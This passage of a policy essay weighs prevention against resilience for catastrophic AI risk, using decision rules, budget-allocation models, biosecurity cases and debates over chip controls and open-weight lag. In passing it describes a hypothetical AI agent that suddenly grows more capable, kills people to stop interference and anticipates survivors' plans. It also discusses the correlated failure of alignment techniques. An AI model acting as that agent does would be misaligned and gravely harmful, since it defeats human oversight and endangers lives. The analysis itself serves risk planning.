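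They intend the principle for a few cases, such as genetically modified crops, which could spread through the world's ecosystems. They exclude nuclear power because they think its accidents are local and its risks fairly well understood.

If the unwarned catastrophe would be ruin, the minister should choose prevention, whether the chance is 2.5 or 0.04 percent. But the licensing scheme would hardly satisfy Taleb and his co-authors, because cutting a yearly risk of ruin from 0.1 to 0.05 percent only lengthens the average wait for ruin from 1,000 years to 2,000. Followed strictly, their argument leads to a ban, or at least to a demand that developers prove their models safe.

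It is hard to decide what counts as a plausible route to ruin. On genetically modified crops, Weitzman took nearly the opposite view, that a disaster was extremely unlikely, because evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes and the wild plants we see are the ones that outcompeted the rest. The principle also gives no clear answer when there is a risk of ruin on both sides. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI could make catastrophe more likely, by leaving everyone dependent on a few models and keeping defenders from using the best tools. If they are right, a minister who follows the principle risks catastrophe whether or not she restricts AI.

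### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND, starts with candidate plans instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise it and test it again. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this approach for AI because people who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on which plans hold up.

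For the minister, the analysts would vary three numbers together: the chance of catastrophe, its cost, and the share of the risk that licences would remove. Prevention is the better choice when the product of the three is more than 2. If the catastrophe would cost 100 units and licences would remove a tenth of the risk, the chance must be above 20 percent. If it would cost 10,000 units and licences would remove half the risk, the chance need only be above 0.04 percent. The analysts might then suggest a new plan, such as to start with the resilience measure and prepare licences that take effect if a laboratory trial finds that AI helps novices make viruses. An incident would be a poor trigger for the licences, because the catastrophe could happen without a smaller incident first.

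The method works well for improving plans, but its users still have to judge probabilities. Suppose a plan does well in 990 futures out of 1,000 and ends in disaster in the other ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely those ten are, and anyone who only counts futures is treating them all as equally likely.

The disagreement is clearest for a minister whose best guess is 0.1 percent but who takes the whole range from 0.04 to 2.5 percent seriously.

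| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Resilience | It saves 2 units, and prevention saves 0.5 |
| Minimax regret | Prevention | The largest regret is 1.8 units, against 10.5 for resilience |
| Precaution against ruin | Prevention, then stricter measures | Any plausible chance of ruin is too high |
| Robust Decision Making | Probably a revised plan | Each measure does badly in some plausible futures |

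Mengesha accepts that expected-value calculations for existential risk still favour prevention, but argues that the next bit of effort might do more good elsewhere because institutions have done so little to prepare for prevention to fail. The paper also mentions experiments in which groups had to pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. If companies and governments behave the same way, a danger of unknown size may get too little attention whichever rule the experts prefer.

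### Should tiny probabilities decide everything?

A common objection to expected value is that a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, however extreme. Nordhaus imagines that we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. In the standard model, where zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of a strike were one in 10 to the power of a million. In a similar puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger can persuade you to hand over your wallet just by promising a large enough reward.

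One answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But any threshold is arbitrary, and the result depends on the period over which the risk is measured. The minister's lowest estimate, 0.04 percent by 2050, is 1 in 2,500, which is above Buffon's threshold, but it works out to about 1 in 60,000 for a single year, which is below it. A minister who applied the threshold every year would therefore ignore a danger that exceeds it over the whole period.

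Weitzman also argues against treating a small, imprecise probability as zero. In his model, a vaguer estimate of the tail justifies more concern, because the true risk could be much higher than the estimate.

The objection is strongest against arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by the value of every life that might ever exist. Those arguments depend entirely on the size of the stakes, and someone could just as easily invent a tiny chance that slowing AI down would cause extinction. The objection is much weaker against the minister's problem, where the main difficulty with the probabilities is that they are poorly known. Governments regularly spend money on dangers with a chance between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 40, and the loss in the example is only a hundred times the loss from everyday harm.

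### Policies that people can't reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risks are too poorly understood for expected-value calculations to be useful. They say nobody can reliably estimate the effects of policies either, including whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

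They also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Licensing AI developers restricts freedom, while paying for better defences doesn't, and a cost-benefit table has no obvious place for that difference. In their experience, many opponents of California's AI safety bill had no financial interest in the outcome and opposed it because the justifications were unconvincing to anyone who didn't already share the bill's assumptions.

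By this standard the minister should choose the resilience measure. But Narayanan and Kapoor do support some prevention, such as screening purchases of materials needed for a biological weapon. People have good reason to want that whatever they think about AI. So the minister could replace the licences with a screening rule for companies that make DNA, and get some of the same protection with much less controversy. This is probably the most useful practical result of their approach, though the approach helps less when the only effective measure is controversial.

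Some of their own recommendations fail the test. They say that most of their resilience policies would help whatever happens with AI, but they put releasing open models in a separate group of policies that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. However, a government that changed course after an open-weight release could only prevent later releases.

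The AI Futures Project argues that great uncertainty is not a reason to assume safety. It wants policymakers to use the best tools they have, including expert judgement and common sense, even without a solid number. It also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of applying their standards selectively. There is no precise model of how AI might erode social trust, and people disagree about what counts as discrimination by an algorithm, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take both problems seriously.

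The charge of selectiveness is fair. The legitimacy argument also treats doing nothing as neutral, but people who never agreed to risk a catastrophe could reasonably reject inaction too. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government needs better grounds for forbidding something than for funding research or defences. The two sides agree on many policies, including transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project calls them about 75 percent allies.

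### The value of waiting

The minister could also put off the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delaying an irreversible choice has value, even to a person who doesn't mind risk, provided that information will arrive that could change the decision. Someone who dams a wild valley can't act on what they later learn about the valley's value, while someone who waits can still build the dam.

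Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of an open-weight model. The release would bring 6 units of benefit, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and would cause 50 units of harm. The expected gain from allowing it now is 6 − 5 = 1 unit. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 5 units. If research during that year reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, the government can allow the release only if the model is safe. The expected gain from waiting is then 90 percent of 5, or 4.5 units, so waiting is clearly better.

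If the research finds nothing either way, the expected gain after a year is 5 − 5 = 0, and the government has wasted a unit. Between these extremes, waiting is worthwhile if the research has more than about a 22 percent chance of exposing a dangerous model, assuming it never mistakenly identifies a safe one as dangerous.

If a danger gives no signal, watching the world for a year is like the case where the research finds nothing, because an uneventful year would reassure people without telling them much. Research can still help, since a laboratory trial or a study of a model's inner workings may expose a danger that has never caused an incident. A government that delays in order to learn should therefore pay for the research that would settle the question.

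The argument for waiting can also favour putting off a restriction. Pindyck notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours acting early, but money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting. With AI, nobody can undo the release of a virus or an open-weight model. A government can repeal a licensing law, but companies will already have paid to comply, and smaller competitors that the law drove out may not come back. On balance, this probably favours restrictions that expire unless renewed.

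The minister can roughly estimate how much benefit a delay would lose. If the danger is spread evenly up to 2050, licences save about half a unit a year at the top of the range (12.5 units in total) and less than a hundredth of a unit a year at the bottom. Waiting two years for good research would then lose about one unit at most. But if most of the danger falls in the next few years, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply, the same wait could lose much of the benefit of acting.

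## How should a fixed budget be divided?

The minister in the example above had to choose one measure or the other. Real governments can usually buy some of each, so they also have to decide how much of each to buy.

One influential answer comes from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which describes three layers of defence that an event must get past to kill everyone. Prevention must fail, so that a catastrophe starts; the response must fail, so that it becomes global; and resilience must fail, so that no surviving group can rebuild. Resilience in this sense is narrower than standing resilience, and means things like stored food and communities that have no outside contact for months. The response layer includes preparations that limit the damage, so it covers adaptive response and much of standing resilience.

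The chance of extinction from a given risk is then

**p = c × g × e**

where *c* is the chance that the event causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 20, 50 and 10 percent, *p* is 1 percent. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors advise planners to ask which number they can halve most often. Counting percentage points would mislead them. Cutting *c* from 20 to 15 percent lowers *p* to 0.75 percent, while cutting *e* from 10 to 5 percent lowers it to 0.5 percent.

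Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. This doesn't follow just from multiplying the layers' chances of failure. Suppose every million dollars halves a layer's chance of failure, however much the layer has already received. Ten million dollars then halves the overall risk ten times, whether the money goes to one layer or is spread over three. Spreading it is better only if halvings get more expensive as a layer improves. They expect this because people do the cheap and easy things first. They add that a small budget may run out before a second layer becomes the better buy, so defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot.

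There is some evidence that returns diminish. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) models strengthening healthcare facilities before a disaster. In the model, the first $100 million more than halves both the economic loss and the disruption to services, and later sums achieve less and less. But this is weak support for spreading the money, because gains also shrink when every halving costs the same. The first halving of a loss of 100 saves 50, and the second saves 25.

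The formula also counts only extinction. Anyone who also cares about lesser catastrophes should give more of the budget to the earlier layers. Halving *c* spares people from many disasters that humanity would have survived, while halving *e* helps only after a global catastrophe has happened.

### Lowering the chance or lowering the damage

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew a similar distinction between *self-protection*, which lowers the chance of a loss, and *self-insurance*, which lowers its size. A better lock on the front door is self-protection, and keeping less cash in the house is self-insurance. Prevention is self-protection, while adaptive response and standing resilience are mostly self-insurance.

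Halving the chance of a catastrophe reduces the expected loss as much as halving the damage, but the two differ in the worst case. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and either measure costs 5. A country that halves the chance and suffers the catastrophe anyway loses 105 units, while one that halves the damage loses 55. People who worry mainly about the worst outcome therefore have a reason to prefer self-insurance, which reduces the damage, as long as it works against that outcome.

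### Where the case for all three layers breaks down

Halving the risk rarely costs the same in every layer of defense. Suppose it costs $100 million to halve the chance of an outbreak, but only $20 million each time to halve the chance that an outbreak spreads. With $100 million, a government can either halve the risk of a widespread outbreak once by preventing outbreaks, or halve it five times by containing them, which reduces it to about 3 percent of what it was.

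The general rule is to divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each layer reduces the expected loss by the same amount. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) derives this rule for two layers, one that lowers the chance that an automated system fails and one that lowers the chance that a failure causes harm. Its equation doesn't support the paper's inference that, when most failures cause harm, money should move towards controls that stop them from doing so, because preventing a failure is also worth more when failures usually cause harm. The right choice still depends on what each improvement costs.

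Layers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose screening stops 90 of every 100 attempted attacks, and emergency teams could contain 90 of every 100. If the failures are unrelated, one attack gets through on average. But if both layers fail against the same ten attacks, because experts carry them out, all ten get through. The formula *p = c × g × e* still holds, but *g* is the chance that the response fails once prevention has failed. Here that is 100 percent, so it would be a mistake to use the 10 percent measured across all attacks.

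Correlated failures may be a serious problem for AI safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10 percent. They then examine seven real techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though not all. One of the conditions is an extreme or sudden jump in capability, which could also bring danger without warning. They advise that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how strong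 the correlation is.

An outside event can also weaken several layers at once. In 1977, a terrorist attack at another airport diverted planes to Tenerife, where congestion stopped pilots from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two jumbo jets collided on the runway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that safeguards may share infrastructure, institutions and money, and that a recovery plan may depend on the infrastructure it is meant to replace.

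Finally, some events bypass a layer of defence. Once a large asteroid has hit, a global catastrophe is almost certain, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food. They expect response to be more useful against an engineered pandemic, because it spreads in many steps and people can interrupt some of them. Their AI example is an agent that suddenly becomes much more capable and kills people to stop them interfering. It would leave few chances to respond, and it might also anticipate the survivors' plans, which would weaken resilience too. Most of the money for a danger like that should go to prevention.

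### How biosecurity planners divide their money

Agencies that protect countries from pests and diseases face the same choice but have better data. They can pay for quarantine, which keeps a pest out, or for surveillance, a form of adaptive response that finds the pest early enough to eradicate it.

The ecologists Moore, Rout and colleagues (2009) conclude in *Preventing pest invasion on islands* that paying for both quarantine and surveillance is seldom the best way to protect an island from pests. Quarantine is better if the first few arrivals do nearly as much damage as a full invasion, and it becomes more attractive the harder the pest is to eradicate. Surveillance is better if the damage grows with the pest population.

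The same pattern holds for pests in Australia. *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures* (Kompas, Chu and colleagues, 2019) calculates the best yearly spending on four threats, in millions of Australian dollars.

| Threat | Prevention | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 15.1 | 0 |
| Red imported fire ants | 0 | 8.3 |
| Papaya fruit fly | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Orange hawkweed | 0 | 1.5 |

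Foot-and-mouth disease is the closest of the four to an AI risk that gives no warning. Without extra prevention, it would enter about once in 50 years, and any outbreak would halt exports and lose about $5.7 billion in trade, however quickly officials found it. Surveillance would also gain little time, because nobody can detect the disease in its first 14 days and farmers would normally notice it by day 23 anyway. Hawkweed, by contrast, spreads by only 10 percent a year, so there is plenty of time to find and remove it.

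These results are consistent with the advice to fund every layer, even though only the fruit fly gets both kinds of spending. The agency faces different threats, so it needs both prevention and surveillance overall. The same is probably true of AI, where a government may want every kind of defence in its budget even if each danger calls for only one or two.

The best division also depends on the size of the budget. When Kompas and colleagues cut the total from $27.4 million to $10 million, spending to prevent foot-and-mouth fell from $15.1 million to $1.2 million, a much deeper cut than for any other item. Each dollar spent on it had saved only $1.40 on average, the lowest return of anything they funded. So an agency short of money that follows this model would first give up most of its protection against the costliest threat on the list. That minimises the average cost, but a government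 might reasonably pay extra to avoid losing $5.7 billion at once.

Managers sometimes invest more in prevention than a model recommends. For black rats on Barrow Island, off Western Australia, a model by Moore, Rout and their co-authors favoured surveillance, but the managers had invested heavily in quarantine. The ecologists suggest this is because managers tend to avoid risk and the costs are hard to estimate.

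### A worked example

Nobody has comparable data for AI. The following model is purely illustrative, but it helps to explain which facts would matter most.

A government has ten units of money to divide between adaptive response, *a*, and prevention, *v*. It faces two kinds of expected loss: *G* from gradual risks, which only adaptive response reduces, and *U* from the unwarned tail, which only prevention reduces. After the spending,

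**expected loss = G × exp(−0.5a) + U × exp(−0.5v)**

Each unit removes 39 percent of the remaining loss it applies to, so returns diminish.

The *tail weight* is the share of the total loss that comes from the unwarned tail. Suppose first that it is 10 percent, with *G* = 90 and *U* = 10.

| Plan | Response | Prevention | Gradual loss left | Tail loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on response | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
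| In proportion to the risks | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Best split | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

The best plan gives 28 percent of the money to 10 percent of the risk. After several units on response the gradual loss has become small, while the tail is still untouched, so the next unit does more good there. The best split is the one that leaves the two losses equal, because another unit would then save the same amount in either place. Setting them equal and solving for *v* gives

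**v = 5 + ln(U/G)**

If *G* is 99 and *U* is 1, the best *v* is only 0.4. The best *v* falls to zero when *U/G* is below about 0.0067. Ten units of response leave 0.67 percent of the gradual loss, so if *U* is already smaller than that remaining loss, even the last unit does more good on response.

Because of the logarithm, people who disagree widely about the size of the tail will disagree much less about how to divide the budget. As long as the best plan includes some of both measures, each doubling of *U* with *G* fixed moves 0.7 units of the budget to prevention. The minister above faced 10 units of everyday harm and a tail worth between 0.4 and 25 units. The highest estimate of the tail is more than sixty times the lowest, but in this model the best spending on prevention rises only from 1.8 to 5.9 units.

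Underestimating the tail adds more to the total loss than overestimating it. If the government plans for a tail weight of 1 percent and the truth is 10 percent, the loss is 8.9 instead of 4.9. If it plans for 10 percent and the truth is 1 percent, the loss is 3.0 instead of 1.6. How much this difference should influence the government depends on its decision rule and on how likely each mistake is.

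A smaller budget favours response, as it favoured surveillance in Australia. With a tail weight of 10 percent, the first 4.4 units should all go to response, and any money beyond that should be split evenly between response and prevention. With a tail weight of 1 percent, prevention should get nothing until the budget exceeds 9.2 units.

### If prevention works half as well

People who doubt that prevention works usually want to spend less on it. In this model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the exponent for prevention is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so that each unit cuts the tail by only 22 percent. The best formula becomes

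**v = (4.3 + ln(U/G)) / 0.75**

The best *v* is still 2.8 with a tail weight of 10 percent, but it falls from 0.4 to zero with a tail weight of 1 percent.

When prevention is weaker, each unit removes a smaller fraction of the tail loss but leaves more for the next unit to reduce. In the first case, 2.8 units used to leave a tail loss of 2.5 and now leave 5.0. Another unit would work at half the old rate on twice the loss, so it is worth as much as before. The government therefore spends the same amount on prevention, but the total loss rises from 4.9 to 7.4.

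In the second case, the government had hardly started on prevention, so the extra remaining tail makes almost no difference. Prevention now reduces loss by 0.25 units per unit of money at the very start, but even the last unit of money spent on response reduces it by about 0.33, so the whole budget should go to response.

If the tail is large, it can be best to spend more on prevention when it is less effective. With *G* and *U* both at 50, the best *v* rises from 5 to 5.7. So evidence that a measure is only moderately effective is a good reason to drop it when the tail is small, but not necessarily when the tail is large. A measure that has no effect should still get no money.

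### Adding standing resilience

Some defences reduce both kinds of loss. Backup power helps a hospital during a slow rise in cyberattacks and also during an attack that nobody saw coming. Suppose the government can spend *r* units on such defences, and that each unit multiplies both losses by exp(−*s*), so that a higher *s* means more effective defences:

**expected loss = exp(−sr) × [G × exp(−0.5a) + U × exp(−0.5v)]**

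Without standing resilience, the government has to buy one unit of response and one of prevention to cut both losses by 39 percent. Standing resilience is worth buying if two units of it cut both losses by more than that, which requires a single unit to cut both by more than 22 percent. The table gives the best plans for a tail weight of 10 percent.

| Cut in both losses from one unit of resilience | Response | Prevention | Standing resilience | Total loss |
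|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (s = 0.2) | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 26% (s = 0.3) | 3.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 33% (s = 0.4) | 1.6 | 0 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| 39% (s = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

As standing resilience becomes more effective, it replaces prevention first, because prevention reduces only the tail loss, which is the smaller of the two. Adaptive response reduces the larger, gradual loss, so some of it remains worthwhile until one unit of resilience cuts both losses by about 36 percent. If the tail loss were the larger one, resilience would replace adaptive response first.

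If prevention is half as effective, cutting both losses by 39 percent would take one unit of response and two of prevention. A unit of standing resilience would then have to cut both losses by only about 15 percent to do as well on the same budget.

These results assume that the same defence works equally well against both kinds of loss, but many defences don't. Patching computers does not protect people from a biological virus, and a catastrophe could destroy the defences themselves. If standing resilience reduces only the gradual loss, it competes with adaptive response and cannot replace prevention.

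The model also assumes no prior spending, but governments have already spent something on each kind of defence. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, known investment in resilience is limited compared with the possible scale of the risks, partly because AI developers bear only some of the cost of the harm their systems may do. If the cheapest resilience measures are still available, the next dollar spent on resilience may do more good than the average dollar would. But low spending doesn't prove that good opportunities remain, and the same question applies to prevention.

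### What the model leaves out

The basic model assumes that spending on one danger never makes the other worse. Spending on response might do so if it gave better tools to attackers as well as defenders. If each unit of response increases the tail by 10 percent of its original size, and the tail weight is 10 percent, the best spending on prevention rises from 2.8 to 3.4 units. Prevention can also make the other danger worse if it keeps useful tools from defenders.

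In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort shifts from attacks that defenders can detect to those they can't. As spending on detection rises from zero to 4 units, the share of effort going into undetectable attacks rises from 14 to nearly 100 percent, and the harm from those attacks more than doubles.

They also solve for the best division of a fixed budget between detection and prevention. Prevention counts twice in their model, because it removes opportunities for attack and makes the remaining ones less attractive. If the attacker is capable enough, the best detection budget is zero. The threshold is

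**λ\* = b₀ × exp(2B) / (2 + δ)**

where *B* is the budget, *b₀* is the reversible harm without any defence, λ is the irreversible harm without any defence, and δ measures how strongly detection diverts the attacker. When λ is above λ\*, every dollar should go to prevention. But the threshold rises very quickly with the budget. If δ is 1, a budget of 1 unit gives a threshold of about 2.5 times the reversible harm, and a budget of 3 units gives about 134 times. So the advice to stop paying for detection applies mainly to a defender with little money and a very dangerous opponent. Nagaraj and Lee present their numbers as illustrative, and an attacker who gives up when caught, instead of switching methods, would make detection more valuable.

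Real projects also have a minimum size. The best allocation in the model may include 0.4 units of prevention, but a government can't set up a fraction of a licensing agency. Suppose the only available prevention project requires 5 units of the budget. With a tail weight of 10 percent, it is still worth funding because it reduces the total loss from 10.6 to 8.2. If it required 6 units, the total loss would be 12.7, and the government should spend everything on response.

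The model also holds the risks constant. If the tail doubled every year while gradual risk stayed the same, the best spending on prevention would rise by 0.7 units a year. But there may be good reason to spend more before the tail grows. In Gan's model of an AI company, early safety work takes little away from customers, because the company still has relatively few chips and weaker models, yet it protects against almost all of the danger in the later period of rapid progress. A government that matched its spending to the current risk would miss such opportunities. Early work is less valuable if researchers cannot yet tell what the later systems will be like.

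Averages can also mislead a government that checks whether its spending is working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, points out that preventing the more recoverable disasters can lower the average chance of recovery even while the total risk falls. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance of a moderate catastrophe, with a 95 percent chance of recovery, and a 2 percent chance of an extreme one, with a 50 percent chance of recovery. If a new policy prevents three quarters of the moderate ones, the total risk falls from 10 percent to 4 percent, but the average chance of recovery also falls, from 86 percent to about 73 percent.

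| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a moderate catastrophe | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of an extreme catastrophe | 2% | 2% |
| Average chance of recovery | 86% | 72.5% |
| Chance of a permanent loss | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The total chance of permanent loss is a better measure than recovery alone. Here, the chance of a permanent loss has fallen by about a fifth, and society's ability to recover from each kind of catastrophe hasn't changed. An official who looked only at recovery would still think that society had become more fragile, and might move money from prevention to recovery for no good reason. The total should also include losses that build up without any catastrophe, such as people gradually losing control of their institutions.

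## What would limiting access to dangerous AI buy?

Nonproliferation is the most disputed form of prevention. Its strongest supporters want to keep terrorists from ever getting AI that could help them make a virus or black out a city. Many critics think it can delay access by some months at most. Even that delay could be useful, depending on what people do with the time and whether they know what to prepare for.

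### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for denying access outright. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the three want to limit what those groups can obtain, as governments have long done with fissile material.

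Hendrycks and his co-authors start with *compute security*, which means knowing where the advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there. New firmware could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off in the wrong country. They expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

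*Information security* protects research ideas and a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Companies would give access only to employees who need it, vet staff more thoroughly and guard against insiders who think everyone should have the model. The aim is to stop terrorists and ideologues. Stopping a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. The plan also includes an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

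The remaining measures apply to models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Hendrycks and his co-authors are wary of licensing AI developers, because best practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause great harm.

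One justification for controlling chips is a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to expect the strongest models to need the most chips. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough for a particular attack, and the number of chips needed for such a model keeps falling.

### A capability that gets cheaper every year

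In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner builds her reply on this point. She distinguishes two kinds of target. A *frontier target* is the most advanced AI at any given moment, which costs more to build every year. Terrorist misuse involves the other kind, a *fixed-capability target*, which is a particular ability such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. That ability may need a world-class computing cluster at first, but often within a couple of years it will run on a laptop's gaming chip.

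Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, governments could monitor the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She suggests using the *adaptation buffer*, rather than concluding that everyone should have every model at once. The buffer is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, for instance by helping power companies rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this preparation is standing resilience.

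Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. One is targeted nonproliferation, which here means delaying wide release by months or a few years. The other is forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

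Her argument is about people misusing AI. She says it does not cover AI takeover, because nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. It also doesn't cover frontier targets, where she finds some of Hendrycks's tools promising. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to train a leading model.

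Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry that permanently denying access to a cheap capability would require a government to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask supporters to say in advance how far they would take such restrictions. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The episode is a good example of overreach, though it also shows that governments can reverse course.

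They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One technical advance that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if the government had neglected its other defences. The AI Futures Project doubts that governments would respond better to surprises if AI had spread beyond anyone's control. It says a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. That is a fair answer while the chokepoint holds, but it doesn't help a country with no other defences when the chokepoint fails.

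Another objection is that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project replies that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, and that hardly anyone else does. Most real proposals regulate large companies or bind governments by treaty, which would reduce the concentration of power and might even help open-source developers compete. The project is content to focus on companies because it expects their AI to become dangerous long before open models do, though at the end of 2026 such a long gap looks optimistic.

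### How long is the buffer?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December 2026. It takes the open model's score on an index of many tests and looks back to the first day a closed model reached that score. The open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the closed one was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

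Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so the buffer for abilities at that level was about two months. Because no better open model has appeared since then, the gap has grown by a day every day, and "three months behind" describes where open models stand today. Companies may have reached the same score earlier with private models, but this lengthens the buffer only if they tell the people who need to prepare.

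The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

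The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 sets of tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests that anyone can download and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so scores on the public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

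An average score only indirectly measures the buffer for any one dangerous ability. The clearest direct case is the ability to write *exploits*, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. That summer, a co-founder of the security firm Semgrep told the same outlet that no open-weight model was close.

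Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. In a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, ran the test, but it had little reason to overstate a rival's results. On this evidence, the buffer for one of the most worrying AI abilities of 2026 lasted about four months.

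### What the months are worth

A buffer protects people only if it lasts until their defences are ready. For each new capability, counting from the day it appears at the frontier,

**months exposed = months before defenders start + months the defences take − buffer**

Suppose the defences take nine months and defenders start at once. A three-month buffer leaves them exposed for six months, and a seven-month buffer leaves them exposed for two. With a buffer of nine months or more, they are not exposed at all.

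| When defenders start | Exposure with a 3-month buffer | Exposure with a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Three months early, thanks to a forecast | 3 months | None |
| When the capability appears | 6 months | 2 months |
| Two months late | 8 months | 4 months |

In this example, a month of earlier warning is worth as much as a month of delay, and it restricts nobody. This is a strong argument for the forecasting that Toner recommends, at least for foreseeable dangers. The table also shows why a delay without preparation is worth so little. If the defenders do nothing with the extra four months, they start four months later and are exposed for just as long.

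Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a modest delay can help. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention. But they argue that if nonproliferation can provide only a few months' delay, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience. Their view on misuse is therefore close to Toner's. They disagree much more with Hendrycks, who wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands permanently.

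### When nobody has recognised the danger

If nobody knows that a model has a dangerous ability, defenders have no reason to start preparing, so under the formula, the exposure has no end date. Delay can still help in two ways.

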